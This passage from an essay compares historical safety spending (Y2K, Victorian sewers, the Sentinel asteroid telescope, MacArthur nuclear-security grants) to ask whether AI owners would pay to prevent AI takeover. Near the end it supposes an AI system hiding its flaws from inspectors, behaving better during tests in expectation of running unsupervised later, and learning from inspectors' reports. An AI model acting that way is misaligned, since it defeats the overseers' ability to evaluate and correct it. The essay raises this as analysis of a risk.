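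Very little broke on 1 January 2000. The Senate committee titled its final report *Y2K Aftermath: Crisis Averted* (2000). Sceptics pointed out that countries that had prepared much less also had few problems, which suggests that some of the spending was wasted. Those countries may have relied less on old computers, or benefited from repairs that American software firms had already made. Either way, owners paid before any disaster had happened, which is rare among these cases, and any programmer could see the fault by setting a computer's clock forward.

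### Sewers and the people who could move away

Of the six cases, nineteenth-century cholera seems to best fit the argument that self-interest will make the rich pay for everyone's safety. According to the sociologist Abram de Swaan's *Zorg en de staat* (1989), the 1832 epidemic killed 18,000 people in England and as many in Paris alone. Even the richest residents felt unsafe, though people generally believed that disease struck the poor and immoral hardest. Panic and quarantines also threatened to stop trade. Clean streets and water in the slums would have protected everyone.

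Fear of epidemics alone did not get citywide sanitation built. De Swaan describes how cities scrubbed their streets and emptied the filthiest lodging houses during the epidemics of 1832 and 1849, then stopped once the danger seemed to have passed. Wealthy people mainly responded by moving to cleaner districts. They could also buy bottled water and pay someone to take their waste away, much as Chinese households later bought air purifiers. These measures protected them only partially. De Swaan notes that a household with its own clean supply was still exposed to disease from neighbours who couldn't or wouldn't pay for one.

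When richer households paid for pipes, they mostly wanted comfort. The flush toilet removed smells that people associated with poverty, but it needed running water and a drain. Builders could install both cheaply in new, well-off districts, where nearly every household would subscribe, leaving few free riders. In older districts landlords would have had to pay the charges, and in England they organised against sanitation and became known as the "dirty party". De Swaan concludes that the wish to prevent epidemics set the tone of the reforms but not their timing. City authorities made connection compulsory only once pipes ran under most of the city and extending them to the poorest streets cost relatively little.

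London dealt with its sewage faster once the smell reached lawmakers. In the hot summer of 1858, the Thames beside Parliament stank of sewage, and within weeks Parliament let the city's works board borrow £3 million for sewers. Londoners repaid the loan through a levy on property.

Research on other places is mixed on whether fear led people to pay for safety. *Private Interest in the Public Good* (Gallardo-Albarrán and Kappner, 2026) finds that the cholera epidemic of 1866 raised an affected German city's yearly chance of building waterworks by about 35%, but only from 1.1% to about 1.5%. At those rates, about 49% of the affected cities and 39% of the others would have built waterworks after 45 years. In the Austrian city of Linz, the same epidemic killed 36 people, and typhoid killed 20 to 30 each year. *The Overrated Effect of Cholera and Typhoid Fever on Sanitary Reform* (Pichler-Baumgartner,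 2017) points out that officials there didn't mention these deaths when they discussed clean water.

Gallardo-Albarrán and Kappner find that the people who pushed for waterworks in Germany were mainly industrial and commercial employers who needed skilled workers and feared losing them. Landowners, who depended less on skilled labour, pushed less. The employers' motive makes the German case hard to apply to AI, because an owner whose machines can do all the work has no such reason to keep anyone else healthy.

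Voting rules also affected how much towns spent on water and sewers. *Gradual Franchise Extensions and Government Spending in Nineteenth-Century England* (Chapman, 2024) follows 150 English and Welsh towns from 1867 to 1900. These towns paid for water and sewers mainly through local taxes. Spending rose as the vote spread from the rich to the middle class, and peaked when about half of adult men could vote. It then fell by up to a quarter of the median as poorer men gained the vote. Chapman suggests that families short of food had more urgent uses for the tax money. So rich voters spent too little when they were in control, but extending the vote to poorer men didn't solve the problem when they had to help pay.

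Cheap loans helped towns pay for sanitation. In *Interest Rates, Sanitation Infrastructure, and Mortality Decline in Nineteenth-Century England and Wales*, Chapman finds that local taxpayers often opposed higher taxes and that subsidised government loans could have sped up sanitation work. But Treasury officials, worried about local debt, restricted these loans for much of the period. The benefits were large where towns did act. *Who Should Own and Control Urban Water Systems?* finds that typhoid deaths fell by nearly 20% when English and Welsh towns took over private waterworks, while deaths from diseases that don't spread through water hardly changed.

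*Cities, sewers and poverty* (Chaplin, 1999) shows that middle-class Indians put much less pressure on governments to clean up the slums than the Victorian middle class had, because they could more easily escape the effects of poor sanitation. They had secured most of the basic services that their cities provided, and modern medicine reduced the danger from other people's sewage.

### A telescope that donors didn't buy

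An asteroid strike could kill a billionaire as easily as anyone else, and a bunker would not help at the point of impact. In 2012 the B612 Foundation, a nonprofit led by the former astronaut Ed Lu, announced Sentinel, a $450 million space telescope to find dangerous asteroids. SpaceNews reports that the foundation planned to raise the money from donors, as one would for a museum or a university building.

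NASA agreed to help with advice and tracking. Physics Today's *NASA ends support of asteroid-hunting Sentinel project* (2015) puts this help at nearly $30 million, but Motherboard's *NASA Has Cut Off the Group That Wants to Save Us* describes the agreement as unfunded, so the figure presumably values services rather than cash. Sentinel was due to launch in 2016, but B612 hadn't started building it by 2015, when NASA ended the agreement. In SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Terminates Space Act Agreement with B612 Foundation for Sentinel Spacecraft*, a spokeswoman said fundraising was going well but was hard and taking longer than planned. B612 gave up on Sentinel in 2017.

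Free riding is only part of the explanation. If a person's lifetime chance of dying in an asteroid impact is one in a million (a hundredth of a basis point), then under the assumptions used earlier, the owner of $1 billion would pay about $4,650 to remove that risk. All the world's billionaires in 2025 would together have paid about $75 million, a sixth of Sentinel's cost, so the telescope was a poor purchase for the rich even as a group. For the United States as a whole, removing the same risk is worth more than $3 billion if each life is valued at $10 million.

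Taxpayers did fund the search for asteroids. In 2005, Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects larger than 140 metres by 2020. NASA missed the deadline, but its yearly spending on the search rose from about $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014. It later committed about $1.2 billion to NEO Surveyor, a telescope with much the same job as Sentinel. In 2015, Scientific American described an earlier version, NEOCam, as one of more than two dozen proposals competing for NASA's money. Finding an asteroid gives people time to deflect it and can show when it would hit, but doesn't itself lower the chance of impact.

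### Private money against nuclear war

Nuclear war would destroy most of what the wealthy own, and a shelter would protect them for only a while. Yet for many years the largest private funder of work to prevent such a war was the MacArthur Foundation. Its founder, the insurance billionaire John D. MacArthur, died in 1978, before the foundation began funding this work, so he can't have been protecting himself.

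The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* reports that the foundation spent $460 million over three decades, then $100 million from 2015 to 2020 and a final $30 million. The total of about $590 million is less than AT&T alone expected to spend on the year 2000 computer bug. The money paid for research, training and talks between experts from hostile countries. Some of it supported work that led to the Nunn-Lugar programme, under which the US government spent a much larger sum to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons.

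It is hard to say how much the grants reduced the risk. The number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000 now, but governments did the disarming and had their own reasons for it. MacArthur also seems to have found the grants' effect hard to judge. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reports that the foundation treated the programme as time-limited and decided to end it after a midpoint review. The foundation made its last nuclear grants in 2022.

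MacArthur had supplied close to half of all philanthropic funding for nuclear security. The Arms Control Association, one of its grantees, covered the withdrawal in *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimated that it would leave a gap of about $5 million a year even after new funders had arrived, which is less than the price of two apartments in the Kansas missile silo. Someone with $100 billion could have justified filling the gap for a year out of self-interest alone if the money lowered their own risk of death by about 0.001 percentage points. In 2024, Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding* still described nuclear security as the field that MacArthur's departures had hurt most, because it had so few other funders.

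In 2006 the billionaire Warren Buffett offered $50 million towards an international bank of reactor fuel, on condition that governments put in another $100 million. The bank was meant to give countries less reason to enrich their own uranium. Governments met the condition, and the bank opened in Kazakhstan in 2017. The condition protected Buffett from paying for a bank too small to work. The funders were also fairly easy to organise, since a few governments supplied most of the money and could raise it through taxes.

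### Which conditions mattered

The table compares the cases by whether the harm fell on the people who would have to pay for safety, whether they could trace and date the harm, whether it was hard for them to escape it privately, and whether anyone could force them to contribute. The last two rows treat AI faults that customers notice separately from an AI takeover.

| Case | Harm falls on the payer | Traceable and dated | Private escape is hard | Someone can compel payment | Who paid |
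|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | Yes, as lost property | Traceable to one boiler, no date | Yes for property, no for the owner's life | Insurers by contract, then governments | Some mill owners early, boat owners under the law |
| Nuclear power | Yes, even after a rival's accident | Traceable to one plant, no date | Yes | Insurers and a regulator | All plant owners, after an accident |
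| Year 2000 fault | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, through regulators and customers | Nearly every large company, in advance |
| City sewers | Partly | Poorly, until science improved | No | City authorities, late | Rich districts for comfort, then everyone |
| Asteroids | Barely | Only after someone finds the asteroid | Yes for a large one | Governments, through taxes | Taxpayers |
| Nuclear war | Yes, along with everyone else | No date | Partly | Nobody above the nuclear states | A few foundations and donors, and governments |
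| Everyday AI faults | Yes, through lost customers | Usually traceable | Yes | Customers, courts and some insurers | AI companies |
| AI takeover | Yes, along with everyone else | No | Yes, if it is sudden | Hardly anyone so far | A few donors, governments and AI companies |

In the boiler, nuclear and year 2000 cases, owners could trace the danger to particular machines they owned. This seems to matter more than how severe the danger was. A nuclear war would be far worse than a broken payroll system, but a company could see exactly what it would gain by repairing the payroll system.

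One way to put the conditions together is to say that a selfish owner contributes $c$ when

$$\Delta V + k > c,$$

where $V$ is what the owner could lose, $\Delta$ is how much the contribution lowers the chance of losing it, and $k$ is the penalty for refusing. For a mill owner or AT&T, the first term was often enough. Reactor owners needed the second, since one owner's dues did little to prevent an accident at someone else's plant. Landlords who didn't want sewers paid when the city gave them no choice. B612 could offer its donors almost nothing in either term.

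The possibility of private escape explains less about when owners paid for safety than the self-interest argument suggests. Easy escape clearly slowed sanitation down, but the lack of an escape didn't persuade billionaires to buy a telescope, and it has hardly made them pay to prevent nuclear war. This weakens the argument about AI, because the lack of an escape is the condition that a sudden AI takeover meets best. A takeover also meets the condition that the harm falls on the payer, though the payer gets so little of the benefit of prevention that $\Delta V$ is usually far below $c$. It doesn't meet the conditions on dates and tracing, and so far it largely fails to meet the one on compulsion.

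Compulsion is the easiest of these to change. Insurers could refuse to cover an AI company that doesn't allow outside inspections, or a government could make inspection a condition of training the largest models. Losing its licence would cost an AI company billions, so that threat would discourage free riding much more reliably than social approval does. The industry would probably fight such a rule, as the steamboat owners did.

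This comparison supports only tentative conclusions. The six cases are not a random sample, and they are well known partly because something dramatic happened or failed to happen. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in sixteen ways, so six cases can't separate their effects. Several entries in the table are also judgements that a historian of the industry might dispute.

A bigger difference is that an AI system might act against its owner, which none of these technologies could do. It might hide its flaws from inspectors, or behave better during a test because it expects to run unsupervised afterwards. INPO's inspectors could apply what they learned at one nuclear plant to the next, but an AI system that had read the inspectors' reports could learn from them too.

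Most of the successes also came after people had died or owners had lost a great deal of money. Congress strengthened the steamboat law after a run of explosions, and reactor owners organised after one of them had lost a reactor. Only for the year 2000 fault did owners spend enormous sums without a disaster first, and that fault had a known date and a test that anyone could run. An accident would frighten AI's owners into paying for safety only if it were bad enough to look like a threat to them and mild enough to leave them in charge. The Three Mile Island accident was both, since it ruined a reactor and apparently killed nobody. The attack on Hugging Face was mild enough, but the companies paused training for only days or weeks.
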